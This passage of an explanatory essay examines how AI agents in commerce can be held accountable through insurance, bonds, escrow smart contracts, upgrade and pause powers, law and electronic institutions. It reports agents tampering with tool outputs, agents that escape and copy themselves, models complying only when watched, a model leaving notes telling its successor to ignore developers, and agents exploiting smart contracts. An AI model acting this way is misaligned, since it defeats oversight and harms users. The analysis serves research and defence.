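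Large companies can limit their liability by contract. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, note that the terms OpenAI and Anthropic set for business customers in mid-2025 cap each company's liability to a customer at a year's fees, with some exceptions. For a customer who pays $200 a month, the cap would be $2,400. If the $50 check protected only this customer, it would save the developer an expected $48 in liability. But developers also care about their reputations, and most of their safety work protects many customers at once.

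A law could require every operator to post a bond or hold enough assets to cover the harm it might cause. In *Agents, Inc* (2026), the legal scholar Kevin Werbach proposes a surety bond, held by a smart contract, for the highest tier of agent registration. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, points out that such requirements can keep out people with few assets whose activities are worthwhile. A translator with a careful agent and $3,000 in the bank couldn't post a $10,000 bond. Insurance could let her take the job, but only if the insurer has some way to make her careful.

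### Restoring the data before paying for it

Recourse, a compensation scheme that Bindschaedler and colleagues designed, starts by dividing agents' actions into three classes. Reversible actions, such as editing a file with a reliable version history, need only an undo function. Compensable actions can leave damage that the parties can limit and measure in advance. Excluded actions, such as leaking data, have consequences that nobody can credibly limit or recover, so they need a strict block or human approval.

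A compensable action might be deleting rows from one part of a customer's database. Recourse would handle it as follows:

1. The operator registers a contract that states which part of the database the agent may touch, how to restore it, which losses the contract covers, how to calculate the payout, and what evidence and deadlines apply. The operator also locks up a bond.
2. Before the agent acts, software checks that the action stays within the permitted area, that a recent backup exists, that the evidence will be available, that the losses are measurable, that the payout rule covers every valid outcome, and that the bond is large enough.
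3. The agent deletes the rows. Software connected to the database signs a receipt with the time and cryptographic fingerprints of the database before and after.
4. If the agent deletes too much, a recovery program restores the backup and signs a second receipt, which records what it restored and what remains lost.
5. The contract calculates the payout from the two receipts. If the evidence is strong enough, the program pays unless someone objects within the challenge period. Covered losses with weaker evidence go to an arbitrator, and losses outside the contract get nothing.

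Suppose the agent deletes 5,000 rows too many, the backup restores 4,800 of them, and the database is down for an hour. If the contract pays $2 per lost row and $1 per minute of downtime, the customer receives $460. If the backup restores only 4,200 rows, the formula gives $1,660, but the sample contract for this case caps the payout at $1,000, so the customer bears the other $660.

Recovery comes before payment so that the bond covers only the remaining damage. Paying first would require someone to estimate the total harm, and that estimate would be easy to dispute. If no valid recovery receipt arrives by the deadline, the program freezes the bond and follows the contract's default rule or sends the claim to arbitration.

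In simulations of database failures, Recourse reduced uncompensated harm by 49.8% (95% confidence interval about 37 to 62%) compared with a system that only authorised actions and tried to undo their effects. The totals from one set of runs, in arbitrary units, were as follows.

| System | Harm done | Restored | Paid out | Left uncompensated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 6,796 | 0 | 0 | 6,796 |
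| Human approval | 3,967 | 0 | 0 | 3,967 |
| Authorisation and undo | 6,796 | 1,796 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Escrow run by one company | 5,464 | 1,796 | 1,198 | 2,470 |
| Recourse | 5,464 | 1,796 | 1,198 | 2,470 |

Uncompensated harm fell by 2,530 between the third and last rows. Slightly more than half of this reduction (1,332) came from Recourse blocking the agent's actions, and the other 1,198 came from payouts. The simulation couldn't measure deterrence, because the researchers injected the failures themselves and no operator became more careful when its money was at risk.

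Escrow run by one company gave the same results as the blockchain version because both used the same payout rule. The only advantage Bindschaedler and colleagues claim for the blockchain version is that it changes who has to trust whom, which would matter if, for example, the company refused to pay.

Recourse excludes leaked data, irreversible transfers, damaged reputations, physical effects and losses that spread without limit. It wouldn't cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. It might have covered the PocketOS deletion, but only if the contract had given the agent a narrower token and somebody had kept a recent backup out of the agent's reach. Those two precautions would also have left much less to compensate.

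### A fixed price for a broken promise

Hua and colleagues avoid measuring harm. In their system, an agent's provider makes specific promises and sets a fixed payout for breaking each one. For example, it might promise that the agent will email only listed people. A smart contract holds the money. Fixed payouts allow the system to cover some data leaks, which Recourse excludes, but the payout may have little to do with the customer's actual loss.

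Software records what the agent does with its tools and sends the user a signed fingerprint after each entry. If the user suspects a breach, she posts a bond and files a claim. The provider then has three days to send the full record to an independent verifier. If the record is missing or doesn't match the fingerprints, the user wins. This gives the provider a reason to keep the record and makes later alterations detectable. These precautions matter because agents may interfere with evidence. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation by the research organisation METR and Redwood Research into the Hugging Face attack. The investigators found that agents had altered what their tools returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

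In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the system found at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any. This rose to 79.8% when the agents' software recorded permissions and other details in a structured form instead of leaving them in conversation. Missed violations weaken deterrence, so the operator must have more at stake. In the earlier example, the operator needed $2,500 at stake for the $50 check to be worth its cost. If claims succeed only 63.6% of the time, it needs about $3,930.

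The system also reported violations that hadn't happened, with a false-positive rate of 6.7% using the original records. Suppose the payout is $100 and users file claims at random after sessions in which the agent did nothing wrong. They would win $6.70 per claim on average, so the claimant's bond must exceed about $7.20 to make this unprofitable.

A user could also trick the agent into breaking a promise and then collect the payout. Hua and colleagues accept this because they think an agent should follow its rules even when someone tries to manipulate it. The risk of such payouts gives the provider a strong reason to fix weaknesses. But in their example of a 0.1-ether payout and a 1-ether reserve, ten successful tricks would empty the reserve, and a customer with a real loss would have to wait for the provider to refill it.

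The system also assumes that the provider installs the recording software correctly and that the agent can't get around it. In the PocketOS deletion, the record would have had to be stored where the agent couldn't delete it.

### Insurance that watches the agent

*Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2025) proposes that an insurer post one bond to cover many agents and charge each a premium, so that every agent's owner doesn't have to lock up a large bond. The insurers could be AI agents themselves. The insurer gets private access to the agent's logs, so it can check claims without publishing the customer's data. One insurer might test the agent's resistance to hostile prompts and another its payment limits, while a third relies on their findings and provides the main bond.

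A customer who suffers a loss files a claim with a small bond. If the insurer refuses to pay, the customer can post a larger bond. The insurer must match it, and a verifier decides the claim. The loser forfeits its bond and pays the verifier's fee.

Hu and Chen prove that honest behaviour is an equilibrium under three conditions. The insurer's bond must cover the customer's loss, an appeal must be worth more to the customer than the verifier's fee, and the agent must satisfy:

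deductible + value of future business > gain from misbehaving

Suppose the agent can gain $500 by cheating. With a $100 deductible and future business worth $300, it has only $400 to lose, so it cheats. Raising the deductible above $200 would stop it. But if the agent can abandon its identity and start again, its future business may be worth the same whether it cheats or not, in which case the deductible has to exceed $500.

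Hu and Chen's condition on appeals is too generous because it counts the customer's loss twice. A customer who wins an appeal recovers the loss once and also receives the insurer's bond. If the customer had to bear the fee, the loss plus the bond would therefore have to exceed the fee.

The proof also assumes that the verifier never makes mistakes and that the agent chooses between honesty and malice. An agent that misreads a file name makes no such choice, so the deductible can't deter it directly. The insurer could still demand a narrower token before offering cover, and that may be the more useful effect. This is consistent with Shavell's analysis, in which customers have a reason to take care if insurers can observe how careful they are and set premiums accordingly. Otherwise, insurance makes customers less careful, and requiring them to hold assets may work better than requiring them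 to buy cover. Hu and Chen rely on access to the logs to let the insurer observe this care, but they haven't tested the design.

The closest thing to a test is a simulation of a different scheme, the Agentic Risk Standard. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Researchers Propose Agentic Risk Standard For AI Agent Transactions*, underwriting reduced users' losses by 24 to 61%, depending on prices and estimates of risk, and collateral alone deterred 15 to 20% of risky transactions. The wide range in loss reduction suggests that underwriting's benefit depends heavily on setting the price correctly.

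### Who sets the price, and from what data

Companies can already buy insurance for AI agents. Armilla AI, which sells policies on behalf of underwriters at Lloyd's of London, offers up to $25 million of cover and says it draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems. In February 2026, Armilla and the insurer Chaucer introduced a product that combines cyber, technology and AI liability cover, with rules for dividing a loss that falls under more than one of these types (Mixides (2026), in *Chaucer and Armilla AI introduce Vanguard AI*). AIUC, a start-up described by Fortune (2025), combines a technical standard, audits that try to make agents fail, and insurance priced according to the results. Klaimee, another start-up, says it bases its prices on public data, 30 questions about how a company manages its agent, and more than 100 behavioural tests.

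Meanwhile, the conventional insurers AIG and W.R. Berkley are moving to exclude AI liabilities from standard corporate policies, according to Afroze's *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*. Older policies may cover an agent's mistakes simply because they don't mention AI, but this can lead to disputes. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes how a business might blame the developer while the developer blames the business's settings. In a survey it cites, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already had losses linked to AI.

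A premium has to cover the expected loss, so insuring against a 1% annual chance of losing $10,000 costs at least $100, and a 3% chance at least $300. Behavioural tests give only a rough idea of which probability is right. An agent that fails 1% of the time would pass 100 independent tests more than a third of the time, and one that fails 3% of the time would still pass them all about once in 20 attempts. The tests also provide little information about the cost of a failure, because a wrong answer to a customer and a deleted database may each count as one failed test.

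Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* argues that nobody has publicly shown how a test score translates into the frequency and cost of claims. It also objects that Armilla and AIUC both do the testing and provide the insurance, so their data isn't independent. An insurer has a reason to test honestly, since it loses money if it underestimates the risk. But a company that sells policies on behalf of other insurers may bear only part of that loss.

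Better data would have to come from actual incidents. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a US government database of AI incidents, modelled on a reporting system in aviation. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes pricing the risk from records of what agents did. Both kinds of record can go out of date when a developer replaces the model.

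### When every copy fails at once

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of causing a $10,000 loss in any given year. It expects ten claims a year, or $100,000. If the failures are independent, a reserve of $200,000 will cover the claims in more than 99 years out of 100.

Now suppose all 1,000 agents run on the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that an update makes every one of them delete its customer's data. The expected annual loss is still $100,000. But in 99 years out of 100 there are no claims, and in the other year they total $10 million. The $200,000 reserve would then cover only 2% of each customer's loss. The insurer could not detect this risk from data about individual agents, however much it had, unless it also knew which of them shared a model.

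Bonds have the same weakness. Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated bursts of failures against a bond ten times the size of the largest single payout. The bond covered eight failures at once but not 16. They say that larger bursts would require a rule about whose claim comes first, a proportional cut to every payout, or an outside guarantor. Hua and colleagues pay claims in the order customers file them, so after a widespread failure, the customers who noticed last could wait indefinitely.

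Hu and Chen leave the problem of correlated failures open. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if the industry coordinates, but warns that dependence on a few model providers is a threat. For catastrophes, it suggests that developers might insure one another through a mutual company, investors might buy bonds that lose value after a disaster, or governments might pay losses above a certain level. CSIS also wants a government backstop, modelled on the US system for nuclear accidents.

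A backstop would compensate more victims, but it could weaken deterrence if developers didn't pay for it, because they would bear even less of the cost of harm than they do under their present liability caps. Charging each developer according to how many insured agents run on its model would restore some deterrence. An insurer could also limit how many policies it sells for any one model, but because there are only a few model providers, it would soon have to turn customers away.

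## Faulty code and the power to stop or change it

Escrow programs, spending caps and bonds are all software and can have bugs. If nobody can alter the program that holds the $180 for the translations, the translation firm knows that the wholesaler can't rewrite the refund rule on Thursday night, but nobody can correct the rule if it turns out to be wrong. Anyone who can alter the program to repair it can also rewrite it to take the money, so the contract is only as trustworthy as that person.

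In *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier calls smart contracts "a dumb idea" because, he argues, a human process is a security feature. A bank clerk who sees an $18,000 payment where $180 would be normal can call to check it. Supporters of unalterable code reply that a clerk can also take a bribe or make a mistake. Both sides cite the same 2016 case.

### The DAO

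The DAO was an investment fund that existed as a smart contract on Ethereum. In the spring of 2016, thousands of people sent it about 12 million ether, then worth roughly $150 million, and received tokens that let them vote on which projects to finance. Members who disliked a decision could leave with their share. Under the published terms, the code was the agreement, and no description of the code could add to it or change it.

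On 17 June, someone exploited a flaw that let a departing member collect the same share repeatedly. About 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million, moved into an offshoot of the fund. The code permitted these withdrawals, and an anonymous letter-writer who claimed to be the attacker argued that this made them legitimate. Nobody had the power to pause the fund. Volunteers saved most of the remaining ether by using the same flaw to withdraw it first.

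The offshoot's rules kept the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to argue. Developers first proposed that the network's computers ignore transactions from the offshoot, but dropped the plan when researchers showed that attackers could use it to clog the network. On 20 July, most of the network adopted software containing a one-time exception to Ethereum's rules. The exception left the record of the theft in place but moved the ether to a new contract, where holders could exchange DAO tokens for ether at a rate of 100 to one.

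A minority rejected the change and kept running the old software. Their version of the ledger, on which the attacker kept the ether, survives as Ethereum Classic. They argued that strangers can't rely on a ledger that a majority will edit when enough money is at stake, and that after one exception the developers would find it hard to refuse similar requests from other victims or from governments. In an advisory poll weighted by holdings, 87% favoured the change, but the voters held only about 5% of all ether.

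The majority had a good case because the victims were easy to identify, the money hadn't moved on, and the fund had held about a seventh of all ether. Few later victims had as strong a case. In November 2017, a user accidentally triggered the shutdown command of a shared program on which hundreds of wallets from the company Parity depended. More than 500,000 ether became unusable, and Ethereum's users declined to restore it, so users won't rewrite a blockchain for a loss as small as a $180 order.

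### What AI systems now do to contract code

An AI agent can now search a contract for flaws for about a dollar. Winnie Xiao, Cole Killian and colleagues (2025), in a project with Anthropic, collected 405 contracts that thieves had attacked between 2020 and 2025, and set agents to attack copies of them on a simulated blockchain. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a test, built with the investment firm Paradigm, that measures whether agents can find, repair and exploit serious flaws that human auditors have already found. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) repeated this test with more agents and added 22 real thefts from after mid-February 2026, too recent for the models to have read about. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) updated Anthropic's test with 12 newer cases.

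| Test | Material | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, 2025 | 20 contracts that thieves attacked after the model's training data ended | Exploited 13, for $3.7 million in simulated money |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2025 | 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaw | Found two new flaws, worth $3,694 |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Serious flaws from 40 audits | Exploited 71.0%, found 45.6%, repaired 41.5% |
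| Peng and colleagues, March 2026 | 22 thefts from 2026 | Found up to 65% of the flaws, exploited none |
| Cheng and colleagues, May 2026 | 12 thefts that came to light in 2026 | Exploited all 12, for $35 million in simulated money |

The EVMbench figures for finding and repairing flaws come from The Decoder's launch article, *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. It reported 120 flaws and a top exploitation score of 72%, while OpenAI's page gives 117 and 71.0%. OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that audits smart contracts, found that at least four of the "high severity" flaws were not exploitable in practice. A difference of a few percentage points on this test therefore doesn't mean much.

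In Peng and colleagues' test, no agent succeeded in any of the 110 pairings of agent and theft, which is harder to reconcile with Cheng and colleagues' twelve out of twelve. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released generally, got the perfect score, whereas Peng and colleagues used models on sale in February. The tests also had different rules. Peng and colleagues made agents obtain the tokens for an attack themselves, while Anthropic's original test gave each agent a huge starting balance. Both versions of Anthropic's test counted the best of eight attempts. Claude Opus 4.5, which is older than most of the models Peng and colleagues tested, exploited 13 of 20 contracts in the 2025 version, so the rules probably account for a good part of the gap.

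The dollar totals depend mainly on how much money the contracts happened to hold. In the 2025 test, two flaws accounted for 92% of the money from recent thefts. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the amount stolen by Anthropic's models has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5, but a model can double its total by solving one more case where the contract holds a lot of money.

Searching contracts with no known flaw is closer to what a thief would have to do. Running GPT-5 on all of them cost $3,476, about $1.22 each, and made a profit of $218. The agents found flaws in two contracts, and Xiao and colleagues couldn't reach the developer of either. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money from one. Four days after the agents found the flaw in the other, a real thief found it too and took about $1,000.

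These profits are tiny, but a contract that can't be changed also has to withstand every later model. Suppose a contract stays in use for five years, a better model comes out every three months, and each new model has a 5% chance of finding a flaw that the earlier ones missed. The chance that at least one of the 20 models finds a flaw is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

### Auditing with the same tools

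Defenders can run the same models before any money is in the contract. A scan that costs a dollar or two is worth running even for a program that handles only a few small orders. But the defender has to find every serious flaw, because a thief needs only one. The best agent that Peng and colleagues tested found 47.5% of the EVMbench flaws. Suppose a contract has three flaws and a scan has a 47.5% chance of finding each, independently of the others. The defender's scan would find all three only 11% of the time, while a thief with the same tool would find at least one 86% of the time.

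Peng and colleagues therefore recommend using agents as a first filter and human auditors for the rest. Six of the 22 thefts they studied used well-known kinds of flaws that all or nearly all the agents noticed. Human auditors add knowledge of what a particular contract is supposed to do. In one EVMbench experiment, an agent's exploitation score rose from 65.2% to 95.7% when people gave it hints, which suggests that a modest amount of expert help can make agents much more effective, whether auditors or attackers use them.

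Agents also report flaws that don't exist, and neither EVMbench nor the re-test penalises this. Companies that pay outsiders to report flaws have to deal with these false reports. *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026) says that one such platform, HackenProof, received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter of 2026, 2.4 times the number in the previous December. It uses AI to sort 70% of them without human help. The developers of Firedancer, software for the Solana blockchain, now make researchers destroy one token for every report they want considered for a reward. A better filter might be to require a working demonstration on a simulated blockchain, since researchers can't demonstrate a flaw that doesn't exist.

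AI-assisted auditing has found serious flaws that people had missed for years, though the clearest examples come from blockchain software itself. CoinTurk's *Yapay zeka, XRP ve ZEC ağlarında 190 milyar dolarlık riski sınırladı* (2026) reports that a researcher using Claude Opus 4.8 found a flaw in the cryptocurrency Zcash, dating from 2022, that would have let attackers create unlimited counterfeit coins. The researcher found it on 29 May, developers released a repair on 2 June, and nobody has confirmed any theft. If Zcash had been an unalterable contract, the discovery would have given users a reason to leave, but developers couldn't have fixed the flaw.

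It is still unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more from better models. Allen and colleagues point out that on a second test, BountyBench, agents were better at repairing flaws than at exploiting them, the opposite of the EVMbench result.

### What a proof shows

An audit can reveal flaws in a contract, but it can't show that there are none. That requires an exhaustive method such as formal verification, in which someone writes a mathematical specification of what the program must do and then proves that every possible run obeys it.

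Take the translation escrow, and let *b*, *e* and *s* be the tokens from the deposit that the buyer, the escrow program and the seller hold. One line of the specification might be:

*b* + *e* + *s* = 180, and none of the three is ever negative

The proof works like the one for the clauses of the travel contract. The line is true at the start, and each of the program's functions keeps it true. Approval moves 180 tokens from *e* to *s*, a refund moves them from *e* to *b*, and neither works once *e* is zero. Ordinary testing could try only some of the orders in which people might call these functions.

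However, the line would also be true of a program that let anyone send the money to the seller on Monday. The specification needs a second line requiring the buyer's approval before the seller is paid, and a third allowing refunds only after the deadline. The same kind of gap could have hidden The DAO's flaw. The fund never paid out more than it held, even during the theft, so a proof of that property would have succeeded. An attempt to prove that no member could withdraw more than their own share would have failed and exposed the flaw.

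A specification can also be complete but wrong. If both the specification and the code set the deadline at the first minute of Friday, the proof succeeds even though the seller loses a day. A proof about the code also assumes that the oracle is honest and that each stablecoin is worth a dollar.

AI may make proofs much easier to produce. A false proof does little harm because a small checking program rejects it, but no such program can reject a wrong specification. If one model writes both the contract and the specification from the same misunderstanding of the deal, the two will match. The wholesaler and the translation firm could reduce this risk by having each side's agent write its own specification and comparing the two before either commits any money. This would help less if both agents ran on the same model.

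### Who can stop what, and how fast

Developers who expect mistakes can build in a way to correct them. In a common arrangement, users send requests to a fixed address, which passes them to a second program that whoever holds the upgrade key can replace. The code may therefore change after an agent has read it. Before locking up money, the agent needs to check who can change the code and how much notice they have to give.

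| Power | Who can use it | What it does, and how fast | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause key | One person or a small team | Freezes payments within minutes, but repairs nothing | The holder freezes money to extort a payment or to run out a deadline. |
| Time-delayed upgrade | Whoever holds the upgrade key | Replaces the code after a public wait, such as seven days | A theft is over before the repair takes effect, and the published repair may show thieves where the flaw is. |
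| Multi-party approval | For example, any three of five signers | Allows a pause, payment or upgrade as soon as the third signer agrees | Signers collude, approve without reading, or don't answer. |
| Expiry date | Nobody, because the code fixes it in advance | Ends the contract on that date and no sooner | One side stalls until the date passes. |
| Circuit breaker | Nobody, because a coded rule triggers it | Suspends an agent's permissions at once if, for example, it spends unusually fast | A thief stays just under the limit, or trips it on purpose to block other people. |

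The holder of a pause key can't take money from the program but may be able to use the key to avoid paying. Suppose an outside evaluator approves the translations and the wholesaler holds the pause key. The firm delivers on Thursday, and the wholesaler pauses the program before the evaluator can respond. If the deadline passes during the pause, the wholesaler can lift the pause, claim a refund and keep the translations. The program therefore has to stop counting time toward the deadline while it is paused. It also has to end any pause automatically after, say, three days and limit how often the holder can start another, or the holder could freeze the money forever. Parity's wallets were frozen after the wrong person got hold of a stop command.

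A delay on upgrades protects users only if it's long enough for them to notice a change and withdraw. A week may be enough for a firm whose agent checks the contract daily, but it doesn't help a seller whose payment is locked in escrow until the end of the month.

Requiring several signers makes theft harder. If each signer has a 5% chance of losing their key to a thief in a given year, the yearly risk with one signer is 5%. If a change needs three signers out of five and the thefts are independent, the risk falls to about 0.1%. The group can still act quickly. If each signer is unreachable one night in ten, at least three will answer on about 99 nights out of 100, while all five will answer on only about 59.

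One deception can fool all the signers. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, although several people had to approve the transaction. The thieves had tampered with the signing software so that it showed the signers a routine transfer.

No single power in the table is both fast and safe, so designers combine them. They can let a small team pause the contract quickly but not move money, and let a larger group change the code, but only after a delay. Mike Blank of the blockchain firm R3, whom Ng quotes, expects the damage from future attacks to depend on whether a stolen key can drain everything or only pause operations. Organisations that govern contracts by vote often add a security council, which Allen and colleagues describe as a small group of key holders who can overturn votes when they suspect fraud or capture. The council protects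 members from a bought vote, but members then have to trust the council.

For small orders, the simplest answer may be to make each contract short-lived. If every translation order has its own unalterable escrow that ends within a week, neither side can change the rules of an open order, and the next order can use corrected code. If the wholesaler has 40 orders of $180 open when somebody discovers a flaw, a thief could take at most $7,200 from those escrows. This approach doesn't work for lending pools, exchanges and other contracts that hold many people's money for years.

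### Agents and contracts that nobody can switch off

In their survey, Allen and colleagues describe a harder case, the "unstoppable autonomous agent". This is an AI agent that nobody can shut down and that may control cryptocurrency, social media accounts and other tools. Somebody might release one deliberately, or an ordinary service agent might escape its closed environment and copy itself elsewhere. Even an agent with a harmless purpose could cause damage, because money and survival are useful for almost any goal.

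The $180 escrow is also a program that holds money and that nobody can switch off, but it is much less worrying because it can pay only two parties and its job ends on Friday. An agent that earns money, chooses what to do with it and makes copies of itself has no such limits.

Evidence on how close such agents are is mixed. Allen and colleagues cite one study in which models created working copies of themselves on the same machine. In another, models could rent servers and write self-spreading programs, but they couldn't combine the steps needed to copy themselves onto outside systems and struggled especially with identity checks. Both studies used models from before 2026, so newer ones may get further.

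Smart contracts could be dangerous even without an autonomous agent behind them. Allen and colleagues imagine a "rogue" contract that offers a reward for a crime, such as vandalising the Washington Monument, and uses a language model to judge from news reports whether the crime has happened, which earlier smart contracts couldn't do. Once funded, the contract needs no organiser, so the police couldn't get the offer withdrawn by arresting one.

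Nobody can turn off such a contract or agent directly, but both depend on things that other people control. An agent needs servers, a model to run on them and money to pay for both. If it holds stablecoins, the issuer can freeze them, and Allen and colleagues note that the two largest issuers, Circle and Tether, do this in response to sanctions requests. Exchanges can refuse tainted funds. A company that runs an AI oracle can have its model refuse to judge whether a crime took place. However, the model might need to see the contract's code to detect that an innocent-looking question about a news story will trigger a reward.

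Each of these measures has a way around it. The agent can hold ether, which has no issuer to freeze it, and criminals can set up an oracle that answers any question. The measures can also hurt honest users. The freeze that stops a runaway agent could hold up a translator's $180, and a government could use it against a charity it dislikes. People who build systems that nobody can stop often do so to prevent this kind of government abuse.

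Preventing an agent from getting out of control looks more promising than trying to stop it afterward. An operator could make an agent's access to money and servers expire every week unless a person renews it, but this won't stop an agent that already has money and accounts of its own. Allen and colleagues leave open how anyone could reliably detect and shut down such an agent where no single party has the authority to intervene.

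### European and American law

Article 36 of the European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers businesses that supply or deploy smart contracts to carry out agreements for making data available. They must ensure that there is a way to end the execution of transactions and that the contract has functions to stop, interrupt or reset it. The article also requires protection against errors and manipulation, access controls, records for audits and consistency with the underlying agreement. The sale of the garden-centre dataset might fall under this article, but an escrow for translations probably would not.

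Article 36 doesn't specify who should hold the power to stop a contract, so a supplier could comply by keeping a pause key that neither the buyer nor the seller trusts. Blockchain companies had objected that contracts nobody controls couldn't comply. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed deleting the article as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. The European Parliament and the Council must approve the deletion before it takes effect.

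American courts have had to decide what the law can do about a smart contract that no one can stop. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that mix users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't tell which deposit matches which withdrawal. In 2022, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on it, citing its use by North Korean hackers, and six people sued. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* on 26 November 2024, in an opinion by Willett (2024).

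The sanctions law lets the government block foreign "property". The Fifth Circuit concluded that unchangeable smart contracts are not property in this sense (Levin, McDonald and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*). The law firm BCLP explains that nobody could exclude anyone else from using Tornado Cash's mixing code, because the people behind it had permanently given up their control over the code. BCLP adds that the reasoning probably doesn't protect projects that keep some control over their services.

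The ruling gives developers a reason to destroy the keys that let them pause a contract. If they keep a pause key, they can stop a theft, but the contract may still count as property that the government can block. If they destroy the key, the contract may fall outside the sanctions law, but nobody can repair it.

But destroying the key doesn't protect the developers. Another law firm, Reed Smith, notes that the ruling leaves the Department of Justice largely free to prosecute. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025. That August, a jury in New York convicted one of its developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on the charges of money laundering and sanctions violations.

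Allen and colleagues explain that such prosecutions depend on someone continuing to run a service, rather than on having written unchangeable code. They ask who the operator would be if an AI agent funded, deployed and ran one. If a person had instructed the agent, prosecutors could try to treat that person as the operator. If nobody was directing the agent's transactions, it's unclear whom they could charge.

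## Rule-making, roles and courts written in software

The escrows, caps and bonds described so far each govern one deal or one agent. A marketplace with thousands of agents also needs rules about who may enter, what each participant may do at each stage, who can change the rules and who decides whether someone has broken them. In the 1990s, researchers including Pablo Noriega and Carles Sierra began writing such rules into software they called electronic institutions. Their standard example was the Spanish fish market, where an auction house makes buyers and sellers follow strict procedures.

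### An auction house for agents

d'Inverno and colleagues, a group that includes Noriega and Sierra, build an electronic institution from a few parts. A role, such as buyer or auctioneer, is a standard pattern of behaviour that an agent has to adopt in order to take part. A scene is a meeting in which agents exchange messages according to a fixed procedure. A network of scenes determines where each agent can go next. Messages are the only way to act inside the institution, so even a physical act, such as handing over a box of fish, counts only once somebody reports it in a message. The agents' own decisions are left alone, and a buyer can use any software and any bidding strategy.

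Suppose the garden-tool wholesaler sells surplus hedge trimmers through an auction house of this kind.

| Scene | Permitted messages | Where an agent can go next |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A buyer offers a deposit, and a clerk accepts or refuses it. | To the auction, once the clerk has accepted the deposit |
| Delivery | A seller lists a lot, and a clerk confirms that it has arrived. | To settlement, to wait for payment |
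| Auction | The auctioneer calls a price, a buyer accepts it, and the auctioneer declares the lot sold. | To settlement if it has bought anything, otherwise to the exit |
| Settlement | The buyer pays, and a clerk releases the lot. | To the exit, once it has no unpaid lots |

A buyer's agent deposits $5,000. The auctioneer offers 100 trimmers at $40 each and lowers the price by a dollar every two seconds until the agent accepts at $31. The agent now owes $3,100, which leaves $1,900 of its deposit free. When the price of the next 100 trimmers reaches $25, the agent tries to accept again. That would cost $2,500, so the software rejects the message, and the agent can't buy the lot unless the price falls to $19.

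In AMELI, a platform that ran institutions like this, each outside agent communicated through a governor, a program that belonged to the institution and passed on only the messages that the rules allowed at that moment. The auction house could therefore keep an agent from bidding out of turn without trusting it or knowing how it worked.

### Blocking a breach or punishing it

When software makes it impossible to break a rule, researchers call this regimentation. The auction house can regiment the deposit rule because every bid passes through a governor. It can't regiment the duty to pay, because an agent that has won an auction can't leave but can stop answering, and then the auction house can only keep the deposit. The software also can't check whether the trimmers work, because it receives only the clerk's message that they arrived. And two buyers can agree by email not to bid against each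 other, because their emails don't pass through a governor.

For these breaches, the auction house has to rely on detection and penalties. If a bidding ring saves $600 on a lot and the auction house catches one ring in five, the penalty has to exceed $3,000 to make collusion unprofitable. A regimented rule needs neither detection nor a penalty, but it blocks justified exceptions. If the auctioneer says "100 trimmers" when there are only ten, the buyer can't withdraw a bid unless the designers provided a message for doing so.

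*Norms at a Price* (2026) recommends using architecture to remove the options that agents must never take, and using training and oversight for norms too open-ended to specify. The paper argues that training may produce an agent that complies only when it expects to be watched, because training rewards the behaviour that evaluators see.

*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) adds that the notes and summaries agents write during long tasks become part of their own future instructions. An unreleased OpenAI model occasionally left notes instructing its successor to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI suspected a bug, because the behaviour gave the model no advantage in training. Whatever the cause, such a note can override a rule in the agent's instructions, but not one in the auction house's software.

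### Economies with a boundary

While an auction house controls one market, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues consider putting a boundary around many linked markets where agents trade with one another in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025). They call this a sandbox economy, and classify such economies by whether they were designed or emerged on their own, and by how permeable they are, meaning how easily events inside affect the human economy and vice versa. If nobody intervenes, they expect a large, permeable agent economy to emerge by accident, which would amount to agents trading in the existing economy.

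Their main worry is speed. Automated trading programs are thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices in the "flash crash" of 2010, and AI agents could cause something similar in other markets before anybody could react. One proposed barrier is a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. Agents could also use this currency to settle conflicts between their users. If two users want the same holiday apartment, one user's agent can give way in return for payment and later spend the currency on something its user cares about more.

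Suppose the wholesaler keeps $2,000 in such a currency and the agent market crashes. If the wholesaler has no other exposure, it loses at most $2,000. But it may have promised a Portuguese retailer a catalogue that depends on translations bought inside the sandbox. If the translation agents stop working, the wholesaler misses its deadline in the human economy, even though no money has crossed the boundary. Limits on currency exchange therefore contain only financial losses. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed economy would be useless, and point out that no single party controls permeability, since it depends on the actions of everyone who deploys agents.

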